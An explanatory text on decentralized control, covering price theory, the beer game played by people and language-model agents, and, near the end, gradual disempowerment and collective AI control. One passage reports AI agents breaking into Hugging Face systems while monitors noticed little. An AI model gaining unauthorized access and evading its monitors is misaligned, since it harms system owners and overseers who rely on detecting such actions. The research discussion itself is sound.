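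Buiter and Eaton built expectations into a model of two countries. Output departs from its normal level only when prices differ from what people expected, and each central bank can immediately observe only the exchange rate. Monetary policy still affects output because the banks can respond to the exchange rate, while private contracts in the model can't depend on it. If people wrote contracts that depended on the exchange rate, the banks would lose this influence.

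The best response in their model can also look perverse, since a central bank may have to steady output by increasing the money supply when its currency falls, which makes the exchange rate more volatile. If each bank cares only about its own country's output, the two choose the same rules separately as they would together, so decentralization does not worsen the outcome. This no longer holds in general if they also want to stabilize the exchange rate, a target they share.

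The euro area has one central bank and many governments. *Monetary and Fiscal Policy Design under EMU* (2000) models them as players in a dynamic game and compares the policies they would choose separately with those they would reach by bargaining.

Britain's fiscal and monetary policies conflicted sharply in September 2022. On September 22, with inflation close to 10%, the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 2.25% and voted to start selling government bonds, which would restrain demand. The next day the government announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, financed by borrowing, which would increase demand. Bond prices fell steeply before most of the tax cuts were due to begin, because investors expected more borrowing and higher interest rates. The fall forced many pension funds to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On September 28 the Bank postponed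 its sales and began buying bonds instead. It had bought about £19 billion of bonds by the middle of October, and on October 17 the government abandoned most of the tax cuts.

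## Markets: prices as a signal that every participant sees

The fall in British bond prices in 2022 led both the government and the central bank to change course. Markets also coordinate millions of people and firms, each deciding what to make, buy and sell with only local information. Shops are usually stocked, which is strong everyday evidence that many controllers can do well together without a central one.

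### Hayek's argument

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that nobody could ever collect the knowledge an economy depends on. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts would have to reach a central planner as statistics, which lump together goods that differ in location or quality, though a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that the decision should stay with the "man on the spot".

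That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy. In Hayek's example, tin becomes more expensive because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Its users economize, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes need more of their own materials. Hardly any of these people know why the price rose, and they don't need to. Hayek compares a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching "the hands of a few dials". In control theory terms, a price is a measurement that every controller receives, and it condenses what they would otherwise have to learn from one another.

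Hayek conceded that the adjustment is probably never perfect and that more rigid prices do this job less well. He explained why a price is a useful short message, but did not address whether some other message might be shorter or better.

### Two people and two goods

Economists filled much of this gap in the 1970s, and a small example illustrates their reasoning. Ana has 12 apples and Ben has 12 loaves of bread. Ana's satisfaction from a apples and b loaves is a^(1/4)b^(3/4), and Ben's is a^(1/2)b^(1/2). Neither knows the other's formula. With these preferences, Ana always spends a quarter of her wealth on apples and the rest on bread, while Ben always spends half of his on each.

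If an apple costs p loaves, Ana's 12 apples are worth 12p loaves, so she keeps 3 apples and wants 9p loaves. Ben keeps 6 loaves and wants 6/p apples.

| Price of an apple, in loaves | Apples Ana keeps | Apples Ben wants | Total (12 exist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

At a price of 2/3 of a loaf per apple, Ana wants to sell nine apples and Ben wants to buy nine, so they trade them for six loaves. One more apple is now worth two thirds of a loaf to each of them, so no further swap could help one without hurting the other. Economists call such an outcome *Pareto efficient*. Pareto efficiency replaces the centralized benchmark here because Ana and Ben have separate goals. It is a modest standard. Giving Ana everything would also meet it, since any change would then make her worse off.

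To prove to Ana and Ben that the trade is efficient, someone would have to announce only two numbers, the price and the nine apples, which each of them can check against their own preferences. *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) shows why no other method can do this with fewer numbers. Proving that no further swap would help both requires establishing a rate of exchange at which neither wants to trade any more, and that rate is a price. The price and the final quantities also reveal how much each person cares about apples. Ana, for example, ends up with six loaves of bread and apples worth two loaves, so apples make up a quarter of the total value of her goods. Different tastes therefore require different messages, and because describing these tastes takes one number per person, the messages need two numbers.

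With N people and L goods, the requirement is exactly N(L − 1) numbers, of which L − 1 are relative prices and the rest are quantities. A thousand people trading a hundred goods need 99,000 numbers, while complete descriptions of their preferences would in general take infinitely many. Segal credits the result to Leonid Hurwicz and to Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, who published their version in 1974. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) reports that James Jordan later proved that the price mechanism is the only one that needs so few numbers and also leaves nobody worse off than without trade.

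The theorem assumes that nobody's consumption affects anyone else and that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two baskets a person likes equally is at least as good as either. It also depends on how one measures the size of a message. Athans's local controller, which hid its measurements in the far digits of an action, could pack any number of facts into one number. Mount and Reiter excluded such tricks with a continuity condition. Walker's *On the informational size of message spaces* found that the theorem holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker considers most appealing, but fails under others.

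Another assumption is that people take the price as given. Ben spends six loaves on apples at any price, so Ana could demand two loaves per apple, sell only three, and still get six loaves. She would end up with six more apples, but the outcome would be inefficient, because an extra apple would be worth two loaves to Ben and less than a quarter of a loaf to Ana. If there were many apple sellers, Ben would buy from someone else.

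### Prices that never settle

The two numbers confirm an equilibrium that somebody has already found. In the usual model of how a market finds one, the price of each good rises while people want more of it than there is and falls while they want less. For Ana and Ben this gives

p' = 6/p − 9

Near the equilibrium, any error in the price shrinks at a rate of 13.5, so this feedback loop is stable. Economists had proved that this kind of loop is always stable when there are only two goods, or when all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a higher price for one good raises the demand for every other. Scarf's *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (1960) showed that the loop can be unstable with three people and three goods.

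Person 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. Person 2 owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and person 3 owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The price of good 1 then follows

p₁' = p₃/(p₃ + p₁) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

where the first term is what person 3 buys and the second is what person 1 sells. The other two equations have the same form. The only equilibrium is at equal prices.

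Suppose good 1 is expensive and the other two are equally cheap. Person 3 buys less of good 1, but person 1 is richer and keeps more of it. These two effects cancel, so the price of good 1 stays high. Person 1 also buys more of good 2, which becomes more expensive, while good 3 gets cheaper because person 3 keeps less of it. The price of good 1 starts to fall only after that, and by then good 2 is the expensive one. The high price then moves to good 3 and back to good 1, and the cycle repeats.

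Scarf proved that the prices never settle. The equations keep both p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and the product p₁p₂p₃ constant. If the squares add up to 3, the product is 1 at the equilibrium and less than 1 everywhere else, so prices that start away from the equilibrium can't reach it. Small errors follow a mode with a rate of about 0.43i and circle forever, as the temperature did in the one-pipe plant under constant weights.

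Scarf also constructed economies for the less extreme case where people have smoother preferences, rather than wanting two goods only in equal amounts. Prices in these economies still move away from the equilibrium, even after small changes to tastes or possessions. Scarf left open whether real markets are unstable in this way, the model of price adjustment is wrong, or real people's tastes and possessions are not so different from one another.

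A laboratory experiment suggests that Scarf's example is not just an artifact of the model. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), people traded Scarf's goods in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out offers and can trade before prices reach equilibrium. Average prices still converged when Scarf's model predicted convergence, and they circled in the predicted direction when it predicted an orbit. However, *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (2004) found that an equilibrium can be unstable under one rule for adjusting prices and stable under another. Stability therefore depends on the adjustment rule as well as the economy, just as stability in control theory depends on the whole feedback loop.

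### What a reliable price rule has to know

Real prices often move in steps, and then they can fail to settle even with only two goods. Suppose the price of apples, p, changes once a day by k(6/p − 9). With k = 0.1 it settles at 2/3. With k = 0.2, a price of 0.7 is followed by 0.61, 0.77, 0.53 and 0.99, and it never settles. A smaller k would fix this, but it would fail in an economy where demand reacted more sharply. Saari (1985) proved in *Iterative Price Mechanisms* that for any step-by-step rule that uses a finite amount of information about excess demand, there is an economy in which the rule fails to find an equilibrium.

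Whoever adjusts prices can do so more effectively if they know how demand would respond. Newton's method calculates each price change by dividing the excess demand by its slope. For Ana and Ben, it moves the price from 1 to 0.5, 0.625, 0.664 and 0.667. The method needs only one slope for two goods, but a hundred goods have 99 independent excess demands and 99 × 99 = 9,801 slopes, because the demand for each good may respond to the price of every other.

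Simon and Saari (1978) proved in *Effective Price Mechanisms* that no rule can use substantially less information and still be guaranteed to converge in every economy of this type. The ordinary rule is decentralized because it adjusts the price of tin using only the market for tin. A rule guaranteed to converge would also have to account for how demand for tin reacts to the price of bread. Prices can thus confirm an efficient allocation with very little information, but a method guaranteed to find one needs much of the information that Hayek hoped people could do without. Guaranteed convergence in every economy is a demanding requirement, though, and an economy of gross substitutes doesn't need a rule that meets it.

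Finding trading partners also takes information. *Market Microstructure and Informational Complexity* (2026) notes that the classical result takes prices as given, and compares the ideal competitive market with markets in which people meet at random and bargain. As the number of types of people grows, the amount of information a bargaining market needs relative to the competitive one grows without limit.

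### Goods that are worth more together

The theorem about small messages relied on convex preferences over divisible goods, such as apples and bread. Radio licenses are indivisible, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose the government has one license for the north of a country and one for the south. Company A values the pair at 10 and has no use for one alone. Company B values either license at 6 and gains nothing from a second. The efficient choice is to give both to A. But to keep B from buying, each license must cost at least 6, and then the pair costs at least 12, which A won't pay. Therefore, no separate prices for the two licenses lead to the efficient outcome.

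Prices for packages can lead to the best allocation. If company A can buy both licenses for 8 or one for 1, and company B can buy both for 8 or one for 7, A buys both and B buys nothing. These prices differ between the companies, and the price of the pair isn't the sum of the single-license prices. Nisan and Segal proved that any method of finding the best allocation must reveal prices of this general kind, even if everyone answers honestly.

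Pricing every package requires too many prices, because L items form 2^L − 1 packages, which is more than a billion for 30 licenses. Nisan and Segal show that these prices are needed by pairing any bidder with a second one whose values make every division of the items between them worth the same in total. Any error in the price of a package would then make one of the bidders reject it, so the prices have to match the first bidder's values exactly. Finding the best allocation therefore takes at least as many numbers as fully describing one bidder's values.

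Accepting less than the best total value helps surprisingly little. With two bidders, auctioning all the items as one package always achieves at least half of the best total value. To guarantee any larger share for 30 items, the bidders would have to exchange at least 155 million bits. Like the results on the tiger problem, this bound concerns the worst case. Faster computers would not help, because the bound is on communication, not computation.

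The bound assumes that any combination of values is possible. If the items are substitutes in a suitable sense, one price per item is enough, and the bidders can find the prices with a moderate amount of communication. If the items only have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds less the more a bidder already has, exact efficiency still takes exponential communication. In that case, giving each item in turn to the bidder who gains most from it guarantees at least half of the best total value.

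### Effects without a price

All these results assume that people care only about what they receive. An *externality* is an effect on somebody else that has no price. Suppose a factory earns 10x − x²/2 from making x units, and each unit does 4 worth of damage to a fishery downstream. The factory makes 10 units and earns 50, and the fishery loses 40. At 6 units the factory would earn 42 and the fishery would lose 24, which raises the total from 10 to 18. Even if the prices of the factory's materials and products are all in equilibrium, none of them reflects the damage to the fishery, so the manager gets no signal to make less. The cars in the section on traffic had the same problem, because drivers are not affected when they make the cars behind them brake.

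If the factory had to pay 4 for each unit, it would choose to make 6, but someone has to find that price. Nisan and Segal report that economists have extended the results about small messages to public goods and externalities. However, a river affects many people, and each may value it differently. Segal explains that prices then have to be personal, with each resident facing a separate price for the same clean water. Residents who expect to be charged according to the value they state have a reason to understate it.

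Sometimes it is better not to look for the prices. In an example based on one of Segal's, a town of 1,000 people can build a park for 500. Each resident independently values it at 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise at 0. About 600 people will want the park, and the chance that fewer than 500 do is negligible, so the town can build it without asking anyone. To prove that the park is worth its cost, the town would have to identify 500 people willing to pay. Segal suggests that this could justify public provision where finding individual prices would take too much communication.

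### Thermostats that bid for electricity

Engineers have built markets in which devices trade. Suppose five homes have electric heaters of 4 kilowatts each, and the local power line has room for 12 kilowatts. Every few minutes each thermostat submits a bid, which is higher the further its home is below the temperature its owner wants. If the bids are 30, 22, 18, 12 and 6 cents, a price of 15 cents lets the three highest bidders heat and keeps the line within its limit. As those homes warm up, their bids fall, and as the other two cool, their bids rise. The heaters therefore take turns, although no thermostat receives another home's temperature.

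This market avoids several of the difficulties above. It has a single good at any moment, and the bids contain the whole demand curve, so a computer can calculate the price directly instead of searching for it. The price also reflects the externality, so when a heater uses capacity on a crowded line, the cost to the other homes is included in what its owner pays.

The economist Lynne Kiesling, who has worked on such systems, described a field trial in a 2026 post on the blog Knowledge Problem. The GridWise Olympic Peninsula project, in Washington State, ran an auction of this kind for a year with more than a hundred households. Households that paid the changing price saved 27% on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15 to 17%. The market operated under a limit on the local line that varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts. The trial is good evidence that, at the scale of a neighborhood, devices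 with local information can stay within a shared limit without a dispatcher. Lower bills alone don't measure the gain to everyone, since a household can save money by shifting costs to other customers.

Kiesling contrasts this design with one where a utility calculates prices from forecasts and sends them to the devices without collecting bids. If too many devices react to a low price, that system doesn't correct the excess demand until someone revises the forecast. With bids, the extra demand raises the next price, which closes the feedback loop.

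### From thermostats to AI agents

Kiesling wrote the post after AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the people monitoring them noticed little. Developers usually evaluate an AI system and then deploy it, which Kiesling describes as a slow loop that runs once. Kiesling offers the bidding devices as a working model of a better system, one that keeps comparing its state with a target and correcting the difference. Kiesling adds that a market needs an institution behind it, with meters, penalties for manipulation, and someone with the authority to change the rules.

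Kiesling claims that people can build a system that corrects itself when its designers get the objectives wrong, and that they have already done so, "just not for AI". The post doesn't report a trial with AI agents or propose a specific good for them to bid for. The analogy is strongest where agents compete for something measurable and scarce, such as computing time. It is much weaker for the break-in, because the power line had a meter and a known limit in kilowatts, while unauthorized access had no meter and so no price to signal the harm. One reader of the post also objected that software agents can do irreversible damage long before an auction that runs every few minutes produces its next price.

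In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents with limited roles bid in auctions for the right to take the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so money flows back to agents whose steps were useful to others, and agents that run out of money are replaced. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the average over all runs was only 43.9%. A single agent with the same underlying model and no limits on its role scored 51.9%. The bidding agents also worked toward a single reward defined by the researchers, whereas Hayek's argument was about people with goals of their own. The later section on people who direct separate AI systems discusses whether markets would keep such people in control.

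## Supply chains run by people and by AI agents

Hayek's users of tin could respond to a price change without knowing why it had happened. A brewery that receives a large order doesn't know why either, but needs to, because the order may reflect a lasting rise in sales or one nervous wholesaler. The *beer game*, a classroom exercise from MIT, puts people in this position. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also had language models play it.

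### Four firms in a line

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player fills the incoming order from stock and decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how many to brew. An order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

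The players try to minimize the total cost of all four firms, but they are not allowed to talk to each other. Each sees only its own records and its own customer's orders, so only the retailer knows what the public buys. The public buys four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on, and this increase is the only outside change to the chain.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which a journal published in 1989, collected 48 games with 192 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Eleven games with 44 players had reliable records. These were slightly better played than the rest, but orders still grew at every step up the chain:

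| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order, in cases | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

This growth is called the *bullwhip effect*, and it resembles the way speed changes grow along a line of cars. The average team's cost was $2,028.

Missing information explains little of that cost. Sterman used simulations to find the best settings for a simple ordering rule that needs only the data each player had. Four firms following this rule would have had a total cost of $204. Perfect information could have saved at most another $204, so at least nine tenths of the teams' cost came from how they played. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because Sterman already knew the customers' demand when he chose its settings. But the players also had an advantage, because they sat side by side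 and could see one another's stock.

The best settings keep the total of stock and beer on order constant. A firm that does this orders each week what its customer has just ordered. Orders then don't grow along the supply chain, and changes in customer demand reach the factory a few weeks late but undistorted. So a good local rule for this game is very short, unlike those for the worst-case team problems in the section on the tiger.

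### Forgetting what is already on order

To find out what the players did instead, Sterman fitted this rule to each of them:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the weight the player gives to beer ordered but not yet received. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in orders. The best value of β is 1, but the players' average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two thirds.

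Suppose a firm is 30 cases short, deliveries take three weeks, and the player orders two thirds of any shortfall each week. If the player ignores beer already on order, the shortfall still looks like 30 cases for the next two weeks, so the player orders 20 cases three times, and 60 arrive to fill a gap of 30. One factory manager in the experiment ordered almost exactly this way, correcting 65% of any shortfall each week (α = 0.65) and ignoring beer on order (β = 0). The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager, who counted nearly all the beer on order (β close to 1), ordered less erratically than the distributor it supplied.

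Most of the cost came from such consistent errors rather than random ones. When Sterman simulated the games with every player following their own fitted rule exactly, costs fell by only about 5%.

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew demand that rose steeply and then collapsed, and some refused to believe the true figures. They had mistaken the effects of their own orders for an outside disturbance. A player who makes this mistake will try to forecast demand better next time, but a better forecast doesn't help someone who ignores beer that has been ordered but hasn't arrived.

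Sterman doubts that real managers forget what they have ordered. But in markets such as commercial construction, no firm knows how much its competitors have already started building. Managers therefore don't know the total on order, so even a careful one can contribute to a glut.

### Careful firms with changing forecasts

A firm that counts every case on order can still amplify swings in demand if it keeps revising its forecast. Chen, Drezner and colleagues derived a formula for this amplification in *The Bullwhip Effect*, and the formula also appeared in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000).

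Suppose deliveries take L weeks, and the firm forecasts demand as the average of the last p weeks. It wants enough beer in stock and on order for L weeks at the forecast rate. Each week it orders what its customer has just taken, plus any change in this target. When a new week enters the average and an old one drops out, the target changes by L/p times the difference between them. Therefore

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p weeks earlier

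If demand varies independently from week to week, the variances of the two terms add up. The variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is then

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 4, the formula gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. For example, if customers buy 10 cases every week except for one week of 14, the forecast rises by 1 and the target by 2, so the firm orders 16. Four weeks later the 14 drops out of the average and the firm orders 8. The formula is a lower bound for firms that also hold safety stock based on their recent forecast errors.

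If each firm forecasts from the orders it receives, the lower bounds of successive firms multiply. If the retailer shares customer demand with all of them, the original formula gives each firm's factor, with L replaced by the sum of the lead times up to that firm. The last column gives the exact factors for firms without safety stock. These factors exceed the bounds because a firm that orders too much in one week tends to order too little four weeks later.

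| Firm | Demand shared | Orders only, lower bound | Orders only, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 5 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Distributor | 8.5 | 15.6 | 24.1 |
| Factory | 13 | 39.1 | 83.1 |

Sharing demand reduces the factory's factor from 83 to 13, but not to 1, because every firm still changes its target whenever the forecast changes. Even without sharing, the firms could keep their targets fixed and pass orders on without amplification if they knew that average demand would never change. Averaging over eight weeks instead of four, also without sharing, would reduce the factory's exact factor to about 10, but the firms would be slower to notice a lasting change in demand.

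### Language models play the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had four copies of a language model run the four firms, with the same costs and jump in demand as in Sterman's games. Each agent's prompt listed its stock, its backlog, the incoming order, its last order and its last delivery. The table gives average costs in dollars over 20 weeks.

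| Model | Local data only | Current customer demand shared | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

(The Qwen model is a small one, which the paper calls Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in its table of results.)

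Eleven student teams at Georgia Tech had an average cost of $3,207, and the best agents' cost was 80% lower, but a few disastrous games dominate the students' average. The median team's cost was $1,735, below that of GPT-5 mini with local data only, and the best team's was $696, close to Qwen's. None of the agents came near Sterman's benchmark of $204, even though that benchmark covers about 36 weeks. This comparison is rough because the delays and starting stocks may differ.

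Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered the cost by 70% without giving the agents any more information. Stronger models also gained less from sharing information. Knowing current customer demand saved GPT-4o mini $2,710, GPT-5 mini $377 and Qwen $50. For the weaker models, knowing demand apparently helped more by making up for a bad ordering rule than by filling a real gap in their knowledge.

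An experiment with constant demand separates poor play from the effects of missing information. If customers buy four cases every week, each firm can keep ordering four, and no message could improve on that. Long and colleagues found that the agents' orders still differed widely between identical runs, with more variation further up the chain and later in the game. In the games with the usual jump in demand, they also asked the Qwen model 100 times for each order and used the most common answer, but the orders remained just as erratic. Voting would have removed most random slips around a good rule, so such slips don't explain the variation.

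Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a version with random but predictable demand. Customers bought from zero to eight cases a week, with each number equally likely, which gives a variance of 6.7. If firms had passed every order on unchanged, their own orders would have had the same variance. Each player minimized its own firm's cost, so this was not strictly a team problem. The table compares the median variance of orders in this study with that of two groups of people from earlier studies.

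| Players | Local data only | Everyone's stock and backlog shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| People, UT Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, UW–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 reduced the variance far more than sharing information with GPT-4.1 did. For the DeepSeek models, switching to a better model and sharing more information reduced it by similar amounts. A simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no significant amplification.

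### More data, limits and messages

In Long and colleagues' experiments, a central "orchestrator" with access to the whole chain gave the agents the current customer demand. Unlike the single controller in the centralized benchmark, it made no decisions. When it added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of volatility, GPT-4o mini's cost fell to $2,171, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Extra information can't harm an ideal controller, which can always ignore it, so the stronger models' worse results were another case of poor decisions.

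The spending limit helped GPT-5 mini more than shared demand did, although it gave the agents no new measurements. It capped each agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand, which prevented panic buying. But setting such a limit requires knowing roughly how much customers will buy, and too tight a limit would stop the firms from responding to a real increase in demand.

In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed what the agents could tell each other directly. They used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When agents sent their neighbors orders and the reasons for them, such as low stock, the chain's cost over 20 rounds was $7,300. In the other version, agents also described how their orders would change under other conditions, for example by 15 cases if demand rose by 10%. A program combined these statements into shared targets, and the cost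 fell to $4,251. Orders settled within three or four rounds after demand jumped, instead of more than ten.

These agents benefited from learning part of one another's rules, which the two authorities in Buiter and Eaton's model also needed to do. But Chopra and colleagues ran only three to five trials of each version, all with a weak model, so it is unclear how much agents built on stronger models would gain.

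### Training together or apart

Training can improve agents' decisions without changing what they observe. Long and colleagues trained one Qwen model by trial and error on simulated games with random demand, using experience from all four positions. They then gave each firm its own copy with access only to local data. In 25-week games, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the highest cost in 30 games fell from $2,847 to $1,353. At least 40% of the untrained agents' average cost was therefore due to poor decisions.

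Training four separate models, each on its own firm's data and costs, made the chain perform worse than it did with no training. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information. But their best version of joint training also scored each decision by the ordering firm's own later costs. Pooling the firms' experience and giving all four the same rule may matter more than which firms' costs go into the score.

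Using the same model everywhere does not guarantee coordination. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model had to choose actions without communicating, knowing that the other players were copies too. Several models did better than the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', in most types of two-player game, but most models did worse than the equilibrium in larger teams with three possible actions.

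Joint training also relies on a designer who can prepare all four controllers, as most of the theorems in earlier sections do. Separate companies may be unable or unwilling to pool their data.

### Two signals that are worthless alone

In the beer game, a good rule can make up for most of the missing information, but in other problems no amount of skill can. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) includes an extreme example from a study of Claude Opus 4.8. Qian made the study's predictions and pass marks public before the experiments began.

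A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 sees the result of an unrelated coin toss, also recorded as 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees 0 if the hidden bit matches the coin and 1 if it doesn't. Each signal alone leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, but together they reveal the hidden bit.

Qian scored the agents' stated probabilities by how fast a bettor's money would grow if they bet according to them. At fair odds, a bettor who puts a share p of their money on the correct value multiplies it by 2p, for a score of ln(2p). Putting everything on the correct value scores ln 2, or 0.693, which corresponds to one bit of information, and an even split scores zero. The model scored exactly zero with one signal and 0.621 with both. The second score is 90% of the maximum, equivalent to putting 93% on the correct value every time.

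Combining the two agents' conclusions still gave zero, because both had answered "fifty-fifty," which contained no information about their signals. A coordinator who collects only each agent's best judgment can therefore lose everything the agents jointly know, however capable they are. A single bit would be enough if either agent sent its raw signal to the other.

Qian showed both signals to one copy of the model, so the experiment tested reasoning with pooled information without testing whether two agents could work out what to tell each other. The result comes from a second attempt, because the first prompt contradicted itself by stating that the model could not see a signal it then received.

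Two other parts of the study failed. In a betting market, agents with identical signals should have ended up equally rich, but this happened in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. The agents often bet everything on one outcome, so a single round in which their bets differed could ruin one of them permanently.

The other failure concerned how a population responds to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. The reward was highest at one position, and choosing another earned a bonus. The theory predicted how the agents' average distance from the bonus position would change as the two payments varied, provided the agents stayed spread out. They clustered in all 72 runs, so Qian could not test the prediction.

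When the bonus was larger than the highest reward, all twenty agents chose the bonus position in every run. When the reward was somewhat larger, the outcome could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a highest reward of 8.4, the agents gathered around the reward in seven of eight runs and near the bonus position in the other. Qian's public plan also included runs with small changes to each payment. Raising the bonus to 6.5 did not draw the agents toward it, but lowering the highest reward to 2.4 moved all of them to the bonus position. This comparison was inconclusive under the plan's rules, so Qian presents the pattern only as an exploratory observation.

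## Whether the results apply to people who direct separate AI systems

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* with its *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts, when it does exactly what the principal wants. If every AI system is aligned, each has somebody in control of it, but the principals together may still not control what the systems do to the economy and society.

Even if each person controls their own AI system, it doesn't logically follow that people collectively control what the systems do together. On the ring road, every driver controlled a car, and together they produced a jam that none of them wanted. But AI systems may foresee and prevent such results far better than drivers can, so the inference could still be roughly right for them. Researchers disagree about whether it is.

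### Does individual control add up?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect human needs for long without failing. Kulveit and colleagues note that US workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

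Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces most human work, people will lose wages, and with them much of their power to buy, strike and bargain. Losses in one area then spread to others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence regulation. People might end up richer than today but with little say over the economy. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could happen without AI systems conspiring or seizing power, and Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

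Critics have replied that the existential part of this danger would disappear if AI systems reliably followed their own users' wishes at little extra cost. Shareholders, voters and officials could ask a capable, honest AI adviser whether a proposed change would take away their power, and would reject it if so. Owners of capital would keep it, and AI representatives would manage it for them at little expense. The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* similarly argues that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a group of people. This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the original inference, because humans would still be in control if a few owners controlled everything, even though most principals would not be.

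In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) expect the inference to hold under the right institutions. In their design, AI agents with different owners write shared rules as programs on a public blockchain, ordinary software carries out the rules, and humans judge the results. Every agent can be traced to an owner, who receives its rewards and penalties. They argue that if most owners are reasonable, individual alignment will produce collective alignment without anyone imposing rules from above. They pre-registered an experiment to test this with 50 to 1,000 agents that share a limited pool of resources.

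Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They apply this definition to individuals, organized groups and humanity as a whole. Control in this sense requires setting and revising goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and sufficient agreement among the goals of the parts. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI-generated evidence overwhelms the courts. A person can also control an AI system while belonging to a group that controls very little.

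In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) adds that the problem can recur at each level. Aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and an aligned collective can still do harm once it interacts with institutions and changing incentives.

### Matching the theory to a society

Applying control theory to people who direct separate AI systems requires deciding what corresponds to the plant, the controllers and the other parts of the model, and none of these matches is exact.

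| Control theory | Society | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The economy, governments and culture that AI systems act on | People change their behavior when they expect new rules, and new firms and laws change the equations |
| Controller | A principal together with an obedient AI system | Many principals are organizations whose members disagree |
| Inputs | Purchases, work, investments, votes | People have very unequal inputs and can lose them |
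| Measurements | Prices, statistics, news, private records | Someone has to decide what to measure, and AI systems may produce the reports |
| Goal | Whatever people want society to achieve | People have no agreed cost function |

The theory's assumption of a fixed, shared goal fits this case least well. A thermostat's designer can write down a function to minimize, but people disagree about what a good society is and may change their minds. The plant, meaning the system being controlled, is also a poor fit because it includes the people who direct the AI systems. According to the Lucas critique, a rule that worked while people expected one policy may fail when they expect another.

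The inputs matter most for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Most control theory takes them as given, and it can be used to work out what people could achieve with the inputs they have at any one time. It doesn't predict that these inputs will shrink. That is an economic and political claim, and it needs its own evidence.

### A toy economy

Let z be the gap between some shared quantity, such as the pollution of a lake, and the level everyone would like. It follows

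z' = 0.1z + the average of all principals' actions

with time in years. Left alone, the gap doubles about every seven years.

Suppose only a statistics office measures z, and the office can't act on it. The principals can act on z, but their own data contain no information about it. Their rules therefore can't respond to z, and its growth rate stays at 0.1 whatever they do. This is a fixed mode, and nonlinear rules and memory can't remove it either, because no path carries information about z to the principals. Even if every AI system were perfectly obedient and far more intelligent than any human, z would still grow.

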